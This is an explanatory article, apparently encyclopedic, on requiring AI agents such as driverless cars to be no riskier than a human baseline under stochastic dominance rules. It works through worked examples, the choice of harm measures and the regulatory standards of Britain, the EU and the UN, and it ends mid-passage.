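# Requiring AI agents to be distributionally no riskier than a human baseline

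## What the rule says and how two harm distributions are compared

A distributional safety standard for AI compares the full distribution of harm that an AI agent may cause with the distribution of harm that people cause when they do the same work, so a good average cannot make up for a bad record on the worst accidents. The standard is a strict reading of "at least as safe as a human", a much looser phrase that recurs in laws and proposals about autonomous machines, especially driverless cars. It is based on stochastic dominance, a method that economists and actuaries use to choose between uncertain incomes or losses.

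### What "at least as safe" can mean

The phrase "no riskier than a human baseline" doesn't specify which quantity must be no higher than the human one. It could be the average harm per mile or per task, the number of harmful events of any size, or the chance of harm at each level of severity, with each level compared separately. The strict reading starts from the last of these. The choice can change the result, since a fleet of cars with half as many crashes as human drivers but twice as many deaths would be safer only if one counts crashes rather than deaths.

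Official texts tend to use a single number, if they give one at all. In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wrote that automated systems must promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough*, 2019). The commission described this as a positive balance of risks. The most natural reading is a total, in which fewer deaths in one place can offset more injuries in another. Engineers use the term "positive risk balance", which *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains as a risk no worse than that of a human-driven vehicle.

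The 2022 text of the European Union's regulation on automated driving has a footnote with an indicative threshold of one death per ten million hours of operation. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lets manufacturers use an injury rate, a collision rate or the energy of impact instead. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses the safety of careful and competent human drivers as its standard but names no metric.

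Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of people bereaved or injured by traffic, published a more demanding proposal in June 2026. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), whose author advised on the proposal, describes it. Before full commercial deployment, automated vehicles would need fatality, injury and crash rates ten times lower than those of human drivers on average, and they could not be worse than human drivers in any operating environment. Crashes, injuries and deaths are three points on a scale of severity, so this comes fairly close to a distributional test. But the second requirement separates results by place and driving conditions, not by severity of harm as stochastic dominance does.

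Neither the British Act nor the EU regulation mentions stochastic dominance. Researchers proposed this formal reading, and they do not always use people as the baseline. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) work on training language models to give harmless answers. The usual method caps the average "cost", a harmfulness score that a separate model assigns to each answer. They object that an average can hide rare catastrophic outputs. They propose making the trained model's scores stochastically smaller than those of a reference model, which means they are no more likely to exceed any given level. Replacing the reference model with the human record gives the strict reading of "at least as safe as a human".

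### Harm as a distribution

The comparison needs a unit of activity, such as a mile driven or a task done, and a harm score for each unit. The score is zero when nothing goes wrong and larger when things go worse. X is the harm the AI causes in one unit, and Y is the harm people cause in one unit. A harm distribution gives the probability of each level of harm. The distribution of Y is the human baseline, and it means little without a statement of which people and conditions it covers.

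The exceedance probability at a level t, written P(X > t), is the probability of harm greater than t. Collision rates and fatality rates are both exceedance probabilities, with t near the bottom of the harm scale for collisions and near the top for deaths. A quantile instead gives the harm level that corresponds to a chosen probability. The 99% quantile is the smallest harm level that at least 99% of tasks stay at or below. In finance, this quantile is called value at risk. Bello, Mulero and colleagues (2024), in *On partial stochastic comparisons based on tail values at risk*, point out its main defect, that it carries no information about outcomes beyond it. If the 99% quantile is a broken arm, the worst 1% of cases may consist of broken arms or of deaths.

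Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average harm in a stated share of the worst cases. For a share of 1%, it is the average harm across the worst 1% of tasks. For a share of 100%, it is the mean harm across all tasks. Formally, the CVaR beyond level p is the average of all the quantiles from p up to 1. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024) lists other names for CVaR, including superquantile, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk and expected shortfall. It traces risk measures in general to the problem of how much money banks and insurers should hold against future losses.

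### The two rules

The first-order rule is

P(X > t) ≤ P(Y > t) for every t.

On a plot of exceedance probability against t, the AI's curve may touch the human curve but never rise above it. Equivalently, every quantile of the AI's harm is no higher than the matching human quantile. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives another version, stated for gains, that uses pairs. Translated to harm, it means that the AI's outcomes can be paired with human outcomes so that the AI's harm is no greater than the human's in any pair.

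The matching is only a way to compare the two distributions. It does not pair the AI with a human on the same street or with the same patient, so the AI may injure people whom a human would not have injured. Koopman and Widen raise this problem about net safety figures in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, noting that risk can shift from one group to another even as total risk falls. A dominance test on pooled data does not prevent such a shift.

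The second-order rule is

E[max(X − t, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − t, 0)] for every t.

E stands for the expected value, and max(X − t, 0) is the part of the harm above t. With t = 1, a harm of 10 has an excess of 9, and a harm of 0.5 has none. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (Guéant, 2026) interprets the expected excess in terms of insurance. Under a stop-loss contract, an insurer pays whatever part of the loss exceeds t, and the expected excess is the contract's pure premium, which is its price before expenses or profit. The second-order rule holds when this premium would be no higher for the AI than for people at every t. When t is zero, the insurer pays for the whole loss, so the rule requires the AI's average harm to be no higher than the human average.

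The expected excess over t is also the area under the exceedance curve to the right of t. If the AI's curve never rises above the human curve, it has no more area to the right of any t, so any system that meets the first-order rule also meets the second-order rule. A system can meet the second-order rule without meeting the first-order rule, because its curve may rise above the human curve at low levels of harm if it runs far enough below it at high ones. Both Guéant and Bello and colleagues state that the second-order rule holds if and only if the AI's CVaR is no higher than the human CVaR at every level, from the tiniest share of worst cases up to all cases.

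The difference between the two rules shows when distributions have equal averages. *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (2009) notes that the first-order rule can rank two such distributions only if they are identical. The second-order rule can rank the one with less spread as less risky. For example, a hundred harms of size 1 and ten harms of size 10, over the same number of tasks, both total 100, but the second-order rule ranks the hundred small harms as less risky.

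### A worked example

Suppose people doing 10,000 tasks cause 190 minor harms, each scored 1, and 10 severe harms, each scored 10. No task results in more than one harm. Three AI systems each do the same tasks.

| Per 10,000 tasks | Minor | Severe | Tasks with any harm | Total harm | Harm in excess of 1 | First-order rule | Second-order rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 190 | 10 | 200 | 290 | 90 | – | – |
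| System A | 92 | 8 | 100 | 172 | 72 | meets | meets |
| System B | 220 | 5 | 225 | 270 | 45 | fails | meets |
| System C | 10 | 15 | 25 | 160 | 135 | fails | fails |

Harm takes only the values 0, 1 and 10, so each rule can be checked with two comparisons between the agent and the human baseline. The first-order rule compares the number of tasks with any harm and the number with severe harm. The second-order rule compares total harm and harm in excess of 1, to which each severe case contributes 9 and each minor case contributes nothing. Between these values, the first-order curves are flat and the second-order curves are straight, so any violation there would also appear in one of the two comparisons.

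System A causes harm in fewer tasks than people do, and severe harm in fewer tasks, so it meets both rules. System B causes harm in 225 tasks, against 200 for people, so it fails the first-order rule. It causes thirty more minor harms than people but five fewer severe ones. Its total harm is 270 rather than 290, and its excess over 1 is half as large, so it meets the second-order rule.

Whether B passes depends on the scores, though. If a severe harm scored 5, B's total would be 245 and the human total would be 240, so B would fail. The first-order verdicts would not change, because they depend only on how the harms are ranked.

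System C causes harm in 25 tasks, compared with 200 for people, and its total harm is 160, compared with 290. A manufacturer who measured the collision rate, or a regulator who measured average harm, would call it much safer than people. But it causes 15 severe harms where people cause 10, so it fails the first-order rule. It also fails the second-order rule, because its excess is 135 and theirs is 90.

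A comparison of CVaR at a single level could easily miss this. Over the worst 15 tasks in 10,000, average harm is 10 for C and 7 for people. Over the worst 5% of tasks, it is 0.32 for C and 0.58 for people, so C looks better. People cause harm in only 2% of tasks, so the worst 5% includes all the harm and CVaR at that level is just twenty times the mean. The familiar 5% level would therefore be a poor choice for rare harms. C's CVaR is higher than the human figure only for shares between 0.1% and 0.7%. Bello and colleagues warn that a comparison at one level is not very informative and that another level may reverse it.

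### Whose preferences each rule satisfies

Both rules can also be stated in terms of who would accept the AI in place of people. Let d measure how bad a person considers each level of harm. The first-order rule holds exactly when, for every d that never falls as harm rises, the expected value of d is no higher for the AI than for people. When the rule holds, everyone who prefers less harm to more finds the AI at least as acceptable as people, however they weigh a bruise against a death. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) states the same result for gains, where it covers everyone who prefers more to less.

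The second-order rule satisfies a smaller group, those whose d is also convex. Convexity means that an extra unit of harm counts for at least as much when harm is already high as when it is low. The group includes people who just add up harm scores and people who think the step from 9 to 10 is far worse than the step from 0 to 1.

One possible d is a step, equal to 1 if harm exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the exceedance probability at t. Any increasing d can be built by adding up such steps, and the convex ones can be built from excesses, max(harm − t, 0). So if the agent fails the comparison at some t, a person whose d is the step or excess at that t would object to it.

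The objector to System B counts incidents and gives no weight to the nine points that separate a severe harm from a minor one, as an office does if it bears the same paperwork for every claim. The second-order rule excludes such views. The objector to System C counts only severe harms, which is not an eccentric view if those harms are deaths. Adding a few more summary statistics to the average would not replace either rule because, as Arnold and colleagues note, no finite list of conditions on moments, such as the mean and the variance, is enough to imply dominance.

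### Why the signs reverse in economics texts

Economics texts state these rules the other way round. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, define dominance for incomes and returns, where more is better, so the dominant distribution is preferable. With harm, the dominant distribution is the more harmful one, so a safe AI is one that the human baseline dominates. Chittepu and colleagues accordingly aim for the reference model's costs to dominate those of the trained model. Applied literally to harm scores, the demand that "the AI must dominate human drivers" would require an AI at least as dangerous as people.

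At second order, the textbook rule for gains uses concave functions, which describe a person who values each extra pound no more than the one before. The rule for losses uses convex functions. *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) gives the conversion, which changes the sign of every outcome as well as the direction of the comparison. An analyst who applied the textbook formula to raw harm scores and only reversed the verdict would be testing whether the AI suits people who care less about extra harm once harm is high. On the numbers above, System B would fail that test and System C would pass it, and both results would be wrong.

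### Pairs that neither rule can rank

A system can fail without being more dangerous than people. People would also fail both rules if System C were the baseline, because they cause more incidents and more total harm. The exceedance curves cross, so neither distribution dominates the other. Bello and colleagues see this as the drawback of such comparisons and propose a relaxed form of dominance that compares only CVaR beyond a chosen level. When the strict rule is used as a safety requirement, the AI fails in every such case.

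For every 10,000 tasks, refusing System C prevents five severe harms but allows 180 minor ones that C would have avoided. Anyone who thinks a severe harm is less than 36 times as bad as a minor one should conclude that refusing C does more harm than it prevents, while anyone who puts the ratio higher should refuse C based on average harm alone. The strict rule rejects C regardless of how many people hold each view.

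Changing Lanes reports a related objection to high safety bars. Modelling by the research organisation RAND in 2017 found that, over thirty years, allowing cars that are only somewhat better than human drivers saves more lives than waiting for cars that are 75% or 90% better. The objection applies only partly to a dominance rule, because RAND compared lives saved, and if the severe harms are deaths, using System C would increase deaths on its present record.

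## Choosing the harm measure and the order of dominance

The worked example used two grades of harm, scored 1 and 10, counted harms per task, and pooled everyone affected. A regulator has to make each of these choices before comparing any curves, and most of them can change whether an agent passes.

### What to count, and per what

A severity scale can rank harms from least to most severe, such as bruise, fracture and death, or it can also assign them numbers. The first-order rule requires only the ranking, because renumbering the harms in the same order stretches the plot horizontally without changing which curve is lower.

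Ranking harms still requires a judgement about how many grades to use. Every extra grade adds a comparison that the AI could fail, so a coarse scale makes the rule easier to meet. If a regulator recorded only whether a task injured someone, System C would pass with 25 injuries against the human baseline's 200, and the record would not show its greater number of severe harms. A fine scale prevents this but leaves few events in each grade.

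An injury scale gives a score of zero to some events that still matter. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about thirty years, treats blocking a fire engine or driving past a stopped school bus as a safety incident even if no one is hurt, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* To include such events, an evaluator must decide whether a blocked fire engine ranks above or below a bruise, which depends on how often such a delay leads to a death.

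Another choice is whether to count crashes that weren't the vehicle's fault. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that is rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars, with the other driver always at fault. A measure limited to at-fault crashes would count none of these. Koopman and Widen want manufacturers to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and all crashes.

The unit of exposure matters too. The EU's indicative threshold for automated driving is a rate per hour, but crash rates are often given per mile. A car that drives at half the speed but causes the same harm per mile causes half as much harm per hour. A software agent that causes half as much harm per task as a person, but finishes ten times as many tasks in a day, causes five times as much harm per day.

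Koopman prefers deaths per head of population to deaths per mile, because cheap autonomous rides could increase traffic and draw passengers away from safer public transport. If automated cars caused 20% less harm per mile and people travelled 30% more miles, total harm would rise by 4%. A reader commented on the essay that extra trips also have value, and that a 40 mph speed limit on motorways would save lives too, yet few people would accept it. Koopman and the reader both seem right, which suggests judging the driver per mile or per task and treating the volume of traffic as a separate transport policy question.

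### One number or several

A crash can injure a passenger, injure a pedestrian and damage a shop front. Combining these harms into one total requires weighting them. Koopman asks whether a pedestrian's death should count as twice as bad as an occupant's, or three times, and what should happen if the pedestrian is a child. He objects to any weighted total because it lets the safety of one group outweigh that of another. He would set a separate minimum for each concern and require a vehicle to meet them all, an approach that Herbert Simon called "satisficing".

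Merging the measures has practical advantages, though, because a single score gives one pair of curves and one verdict. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) combined eight automatic measures of a language model's answers into one score, a "portfolio", and compared models under both orders of dominance. The method of comparison still mattered even with a single score. Ranking by average win rate (how often a model beats the others) put Flan-T5 sixth, while the other rankings put it close to last. Nitsure and colleagues attribute the difference to failures that the win rate doesn't capture.

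### First order or second order

With a merged score, the choice of order depends largely on how far people agree about the weights given to different harms. Let a severe harm weigh w times as much as a minor one. Over 10,000 tasks, System B's total harm is 220 + 5w and the human total is 190 + 10w, so B's total is no higher when w is at least 6. The second-order rule compares these totals and also harm in excess of 1, which is 5(w − 1) for B and 10(w − 1) for humans, so B does better on that comparison at any w above 1. B therefore meets the second-order rule only when w is at least 6, and it fails the first-order rule at every w.

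The main argument for the first-order rule is that nobody has to defend a value of w, and a manufacturer can't make a bad record pass by adjusting the scores. The drawback is that the rule rejects systems like B, which halves severe harm. Keeping people in the job instead of using B prevents 30 minor harms but allows five additional severe ones. If the minor harms are scratches and the severe ones are deaths, hardly anyone would defend that choice.

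The second-order rule accepts B, but it relies on assigning numbers to harms. Two regulators who set w at 10 and at 100 don't need to settle their disagreement, because B passes and C fails at both values. C's harm in excess of 1 is 15(w − 1), compared with 10(w − 1) for people, which is worse at any w above 1. A manufacturer could therefore report the range of weights over which the verdict holds, and regulators would only need to argue about whether the true weight might lie outside it. With more than two grades of harm, the spacing between grades also matters, and the range is harder to describe.

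There are also third-order and higher rules. According to *PySDTest* (2023), which describes a software package for dominance tests, each higher order covers a smaller class of preferences, so the rule becomes easier to meet. System C would still fail at every order, because only severe harms exceed any threshold between 1 and 10, and C causes more of them than people do.

The second-order rule looks like the better default for most purposes. The first-order rule suits harms that people can rank but cannot sensibly put on a common scale.

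### When the curves cross

System B's exceedance curve crosses the human one, as System C's does, and under the strict rule such cases are decided in favour of whoever already does the job. Crossing is common even between ordinary distributions. *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order* (Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2018) points out that one normal (bell-shaped) distribution can first-order dominate another only if both have the same spread. One of its examples has averages of 100 and 116 and standard deviations of 10 and 20. If these figures measure harm and the AI's come first, the AI has the lower average and half the spread. It still fails the first-order rule, because people do better in roughly the mildest 5% of cases, but it meets the second-order rule.

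The second-order rule can also be too strict. *Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (Hu and Stepanyan, 2018) compares a lottery ticket that pays $2 with 99% probability, and otherwise nothing, with one that always pays a cent. Almost anyone would take the first ticket, but dominance of any order fails to rank it higher, because one permitted utility function assigns enormous value to the first cent and almost none to the rest. The equivalent in harm is an AI that causes none in 99 tasks out of 100 and 2 units in the other, compared with people who cause 1.99 units every time. The AI fails both rules because its worst harm is 0.01 units higher than theirs.

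### Relaxing the rule

Leshno and Levy introduced almost stochastic dominance in 2002 for cases like this. It allows the curves to cross if the violation is small compared with the whole difference between them. *Almost Dominance* (Song and Sun, 2023) gives the definition. In terms of harm, the violation ratio is the area between the two exceedance curves where the AI's is higher, divided by the total area between them. The ratio is zero under strict dominance, and the regulator chooses a tolerance below one half.

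For System B, the AI's curve is higher by 25 tasks per 10,000 over harms from 0 to 1, an area of 25. It is lower by 5 tasks per 10,000 over harms from 1 to 10, an area of 45. The first area is 25/70 of the total, or about 0.36. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) uses 0.05 as an example of a tolerance, and B's ratio is far above that. At a tolerance of 0.5, the rule would just compare averages, because the two areas are equal exactly when the averages are.

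A violation ratio also indicates whose preferences the rule satisfies. Leshno and Levy proved that almost dominance with tolerance ε is equivalent to agreement among all people who never weigh an extra unit of harm more than (1/ε − 1) times as heavily at one point on the scale as at another. For B this limit is 1.8. Someone who minds the first unit of harm 1.5 times as much as each later unit would accept B, but someone who minds it twice as much would reject it.

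This relaxation has a serious problem as a safety rule, because any tolerance loose enough to admit B would also admit C, which causes severe harms 50% more often than people do. System C's curve is higher only over harms from 1 to 10, with an area of 45, and is lower by 175 tasks over harms from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 45/220, or about 0.20. The limit on preferences excludes people who care very little about additional severity, but it also excludes people who care about it a great deal, who are the ones a safety rule should protect.

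The ratio depends on the harm scores, too. If a severe harm weighed 100 instead of 10, B's ratio would fall to 0.05. Del Barrio and colleagues prefer indices that no renumbering of the grades can change. One of theirs is the share of quantiles that are in the wrong order. Nitsure and colleagues take a different approach and square the gaps between quantiles before adding them up, so one large gap counts for more than many small ones. The results for B and C vary widely:

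| Measure of violation | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Area between exceedance curves (Leshno and Levy) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Squared gaps between quantiles (Nitsure and colleagues) | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Share of quantiles in the wrong order (del Barrio and colleagues) | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| Area between second-order curves (Baíllo and colleagues) | 0 | 0.81 |

The share of quantiles avoids disputes about scores, but it counts a scratch instead of no harm the same as a death instead of a scratch. Squaring the gaps separates B from C on these numbers, but how heavily it penalizes large gaps is arbitrary. The second-order ratio separates them most clearly. Baíllo and colleagues note that it generally requires either an upper limit on harm or equal averages. The example meets this requirement because harm is limited to 10.

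A relaxation could also lie between the two orders, and *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (2026) studies such rules. For harm, one could allow each extra unit to count for less as harm grows, but only by a stated factor, and to count for more without limit. B passes if the factor is at most 1.8, and C always fails. This rule avoids the flaw in Leshno and Levy's version and excludes only the most extreme form of indifference to severity.

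Hu and Stepanyan start instead from one decision maker's utility function and require agreement among all functions close to it. They determine how close the functions must be by asking the decision maker which of several increasingly risky lottery tickets they would still buy. A regulator could do the same with a series of hypothetical accident records, but the resulting rule would be only as legitimate as the person or body that supplied the answers.

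A spectral risk measure goes further and gives up unanimity. It is a weighted average of harm across the distribution, with at least as much weight on worse outcomes as on better ones. CVaR and the ordinary average are both special cases. Song and Sun explain that, for incomes, averages weighted by rank agree with second-order dominance when they give more weight to the worse-off. For harm, this means that any AI that meets the second-order rule also scores at least as well as people on every spectral measure.

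Suppose a regulator counts harm in the worst 20 of every 10,000 tasks k times as heavily as harm in the rest. People score 110k + 180, B scores 65k + 205 and C scores 155k + 5. B does better than people for every k of 1 or more. C does better than people if k is below about 3.9 and worse if it is higher. The regulator can therefore reach a verdict on every system, including those whose curves cross, but one who chose k = 3 would approve C, and anyone who thinks k should be 5 could legitimately object.

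Some familiar measures of risk are incompatible with dominance. Nitsure and colleagues list the standard deviation as inconsistent with the second-order rule. Suppose people caused a harm of 10 in every task, and an AI caused that harm in half of the tasks and none in the rest. The AI would be better by any reasonable view. Its harm would have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, while people's would have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 0. A rule that added two standard deviations to the average would give 15 for the AI and 10 for people, and so would rank the AI as riskier.

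### Harms that should stay separate

If no exchange rate between two kinds of harm is acceptable, each task can have a list of harm scores instead of a single score. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of pairing outcomes to such lists. Applied to harm, its definition requires a way to pair AI outcomes with human ones so that the AI's harm is no greater on any item in any pair. A fall in occupant injuries then can't offset an increase in pedestrian injuries.

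The definition also accounts for harms that occur together, which a single combined score can hide. Suppose that over the same number of miles, human drivers injure ten occupants and ten pedestrians in twenty separate crashes, while an AI injures the same numbers in ten crashes that each injure one occupant and one pedestrian. The total injuries match, as do the separate records for occupants and pedestrians, but the AI fails because the human drivers never injure two people at once. If the roles were reversed, the AI would also fail, because it would have twice as many crashes.

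*Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding version. For first-order comparisons of harm, it amounts to requiring that, for any combination of limits, the AI be no more likely than people to exceed them all at once. The AI with twenty single-injury crashes would pass this test, but the one with ten double-injury crashes would not. That seems reasonable if emergency services struggle with multiple casualties, but less so if each crash does harm beyond the injuries.

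Some items on the list may have natural units, such as money for property damage, while others can only be ranked. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) develops a form of dominance for such mixtures and uses it to compare classification programs on several quality criteria at once.

All these tests need more data as the list grows. Rioux and colleagues note that the usual estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of items. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data with three items and 32 times as much with five. Rioux and colleagues reduce the problem by smoothing the comparison, which means they estimate a slightly different quantity.

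### Whose harm counts

So far, an injury has counted the same whoever suffers it. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman describes a world in which every American car becomes autonomous overnight and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. All 10,000 are children on marked crossings in school zones, killed by speeding cars that have run red lights. He doubts that the public would see this as 30,000 lives saved. These cars would pass a pooled dominance test if lesser injuries fell too.

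The example combines several things people object to: the victims are children, the cars break the law, and a careful driver would have avoided the deaths. Part of the outrage would surely be about recklessness, which a rule on traffic offences could deal with. Koopman isolates the shift of risk better in another case, where affluent robotaxi passengers face no risk of death but the risk to pedestrians triples. Based on the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, that would mean about 22,600, still far below 40,000. Koopman and Widen quote a smaller version from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians die.

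One reply is to require dominance separately for each group, which would rule out all three cases. A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles supports this approach, recommending that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. The objection is that in Goodall's case, 900 more people would die overall under this requirement. Its defenders can answer that the 100 pedestrians gained nothing from the cars that killed them. That is a reason to give their deaths extra weight, but it's less clear that it justifies rejecting the cars no matter how many other lives they would save.

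Separate tests against the human record also treat the present distribution of risk as fair. If human drivers put pedestrians at high risk, automated vehicles could put them at the same high risk and still pass. The European report went further and suggested that automated vehicles should help correct existing inequalities.

The most practical difficulty is the amount of driving required. Koopman and Widen give a rate of about one death per 74 million miles in the United States. Pedestrians account for roughly a fifth of deaths, or one per 390 million miles. Even a fleet that killed nobody would need to drive about three times these distances to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human one. That is about 220 million miles for all deaths and nearly 1.2 billion for pedestrian deaths. Koopman and Widen also list road workers, children, elderly people, cyclists and people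 with darker skin as groups that might need protection, and most of these would require even more miles.

Small groups also produce false alarms. Suppose ten groups would each expect two deaths at the human rate, and an AI driver halves the risk in all of them. Each group still has an 8% chance of three or more deaths, and the chance that at least one of the ten looks worse off than under human drivers is about 57%. A regulator who banned any system that made a group look worse off would therefore probably ban this one, even though it is twice as safe for everybody.

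A regulator can reduce the data it needs by testing only a few broad groups for dominance and, for smaller groups, counting injuries, which are much more frequent than deaths. Using injuries works only if the groups with more injuries also have more deaths. For the rest, Koopman suggests asking of each crash whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided severe harm. If an investigator found that two cars had run red lights outside schools, they would not need a billion miles of data to demand a repair.

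## Choosing the human baseline

Koopman's reasonable driver is only one baseline a regulator could choose for an AI. The baseline could also be the average of everyone who does the work, including people who do it drunk or half asleep. It could be the best expert, or an ordinary person with the most modern tools. These people cause different amounts of harm, so an AI with the same record can pass against one baseline and fail against another.

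### "Careful and competent" in British and UN rules

In January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, published a joint report on automated vehicles. They had consulted on three possible standards, which they ranked from most to least safe:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
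- overall, safer than the average human driver

Of 89 respondents, 24 chose the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver and 5 the driver without a fault accident. The other 38 wanted a variation or something else. The Law Commissions concluded that the choice was political and recommended that ministers publish a measurable standard.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to draw up safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better "than it would otherwise be". The baseline for the first aim is a type of driver, while the baseline for the second is road safety without automated vehicles. An AI can achieve either aim without the other.

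The Automated Vehicles Act allows a safety standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport's consultation paper on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (June 2026), proposed "equivalent". It argued that this is already stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes impaired and distracted drivers. Nobody had defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and when the department had asked what one would look like, many respondents described much the same behaviour as for careful and competent driving. The department also expected that a stricter British rule would go beyond the international one and delay the cars' introduction, and with it any reduction in deaths they might bring.

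The international rule is a draft UN regulation on automated driving, which a UN vehicle standards forum approved in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In the passage the Department for Transport quotes, the regulation requires automated driving, "as a general concept", to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

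GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance that leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or a combination, with no presumption that any of these is better. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same regulation using different baselines.

### Too low, or too vague

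Many people think the standard is too low. The department collected 80 responses in 2025, and its summary, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), records the complaint that the standard implies accepting the current number of deaths. Some respondents also found it unambitious for machines that never get distracted. In an earlier consultation, reported in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), 56% of responses favoured the standard and 39% opposed it, and none of the opponents thought it too strict.

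The more serious objection for a distributional test is that nobody has defined the phrase. Some respondents in 2025 pointed out that case law sets no absolute standard for careless driving, so it can't provide one for careful driving either. The technology companies' association techUK adds that the phrase may mean different things in different jurisdictions and driving environments.

The department answers by describing behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This doesn't follow for rare failures, because a car could show every listed behaviour in testing and still make an error, once in fifty million miles, that no attentive person would make. A list of behaviours also contains no exceedance probabilities, which the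 dominance rule needs to compare the AI with the baseline.

The department considered a numerical target but decided against one because British deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and because collision records don't cover every collision.

A more definite baseline is a reference driver, a model of an attentive person in the same situation as the AI, with an assumed reaction time. Some respondents in 2025 cited 1.6 seconds as the reaction time that courts consider reasonable. A car at 30 mph travels about 21 metres in that time. The model can show whether a careful person would have avoided a particular crash. Turning it into a harm distribution also requires knowing how often each situation arises and how often careful people cause dangerous situations themselves.

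Hindsight can make the standard impossibly high. If people treat every crash as proof that the driver wasn't careful, the baseline becomes a person who never crashes. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in which participants often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the road incidents they discussed.

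A usable definition must rely on facts from before the crash, such as whether the driver was sober. The draft British principles come close, since they call for comparison with drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. But leaving out every driver who breaks a traffic rule would remove much of the harm the baseline should include, because drivers who cause crashes have often just broken one.

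### The best drivers

Some workshop participants wanted AI to match the top 5% of drivers, or people who have passed an advanced driving test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar standard, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

A qualification is a better way to find expert drivers than a clean record. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, told the Law Commissions that, by a rough calculation from American statistics, the average driver has an accident once every 50,000 hours, or once every 137 years for someone who drives an hour a day. Even if the true rate were five times higher, most careless drivers would go many years without an accident. The standard of a driver who does not cause a fault accident has the same problem, because nearly every driver meets it in any one year.

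But there are few experts, so they drive few miles in total. A thousand examiners who each drove 10,000 miles a year would cover 10 million miles a year between them. If they caused one death per 200 million miles, a regulator would wait 20 years on average for the first. An expert baseline could work for minor crashes or for performance on a test track, but there would be too little data to estimate the severe end of a harm distribution.

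### How far the choice moves the bar

American figures illustrate the gap between average and careful drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) reports 42,795 road deaths in 2022 over about 3.2 trillion miles. That is about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The paper also cites Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths, which is 0.5 per 100 million. An AI that caused one death per 100 million miles would be about a quarter safer than the average driver and twice as deadly as an unimpaired one.

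The stricter baseline also requires more evidence. A fleet that killed nobody would need to drive about 600 million miles to show that it was safer than Koopman's figure, compared with 220 million for the looser baseline.

If all American driving in 2022 had matched his round figure of one death per 200 million miles, it would have caused 16,000 deaths, so impaired drivers would have to account for at least 26,800 of the actual total. Brookings quotes an estimate that 30% of deaths involve drunk drivers, which is about 12,800. Drugs, tiredness and distraction would have to account for the other 14,000. That is possible, but police can't test a driver for tiredness after a crash as they can for alcohol, and a regulator who adopted the figure would have trouble defending it against a manufacturer who preferred one death per 150 million miles.

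### The average driver as a mixture

Some drivers cause far more harm than others, and an average obscures this. Suppose that careful drivers cover 90% of miles and cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, while impaired drivers cover the other 10% and cause 9 deaths per 100 million miles. The overall rate is 1.35. An AI with a rate of 1.0 is below this average, but its rate is twice that of careful drivers.

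Even an AI that passes a dominance test against a mixed population of drivers can be riskier than the careful drivers at every level of harm. The population's exceedance probability at each level is the average of its groups' probabilities, weighted by miles, so riskier drivers raise it above that of the careful drivers. The AI's exceedance probability can fall between the two at every level.

The Law Commissions objected to such a baseline on moral grounds. It would allow automated vehicles to have occasional collisions like those of drunk or disqualified drivers as an acceptable part of the business, even though courts send people to prison for driving that way.

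Whether this AI saves lives depends on whose driving it replaces. It would cause 1,000 deaths over 100 billion miles. The table shows how many deaths human drivers would have caused over the same distance.
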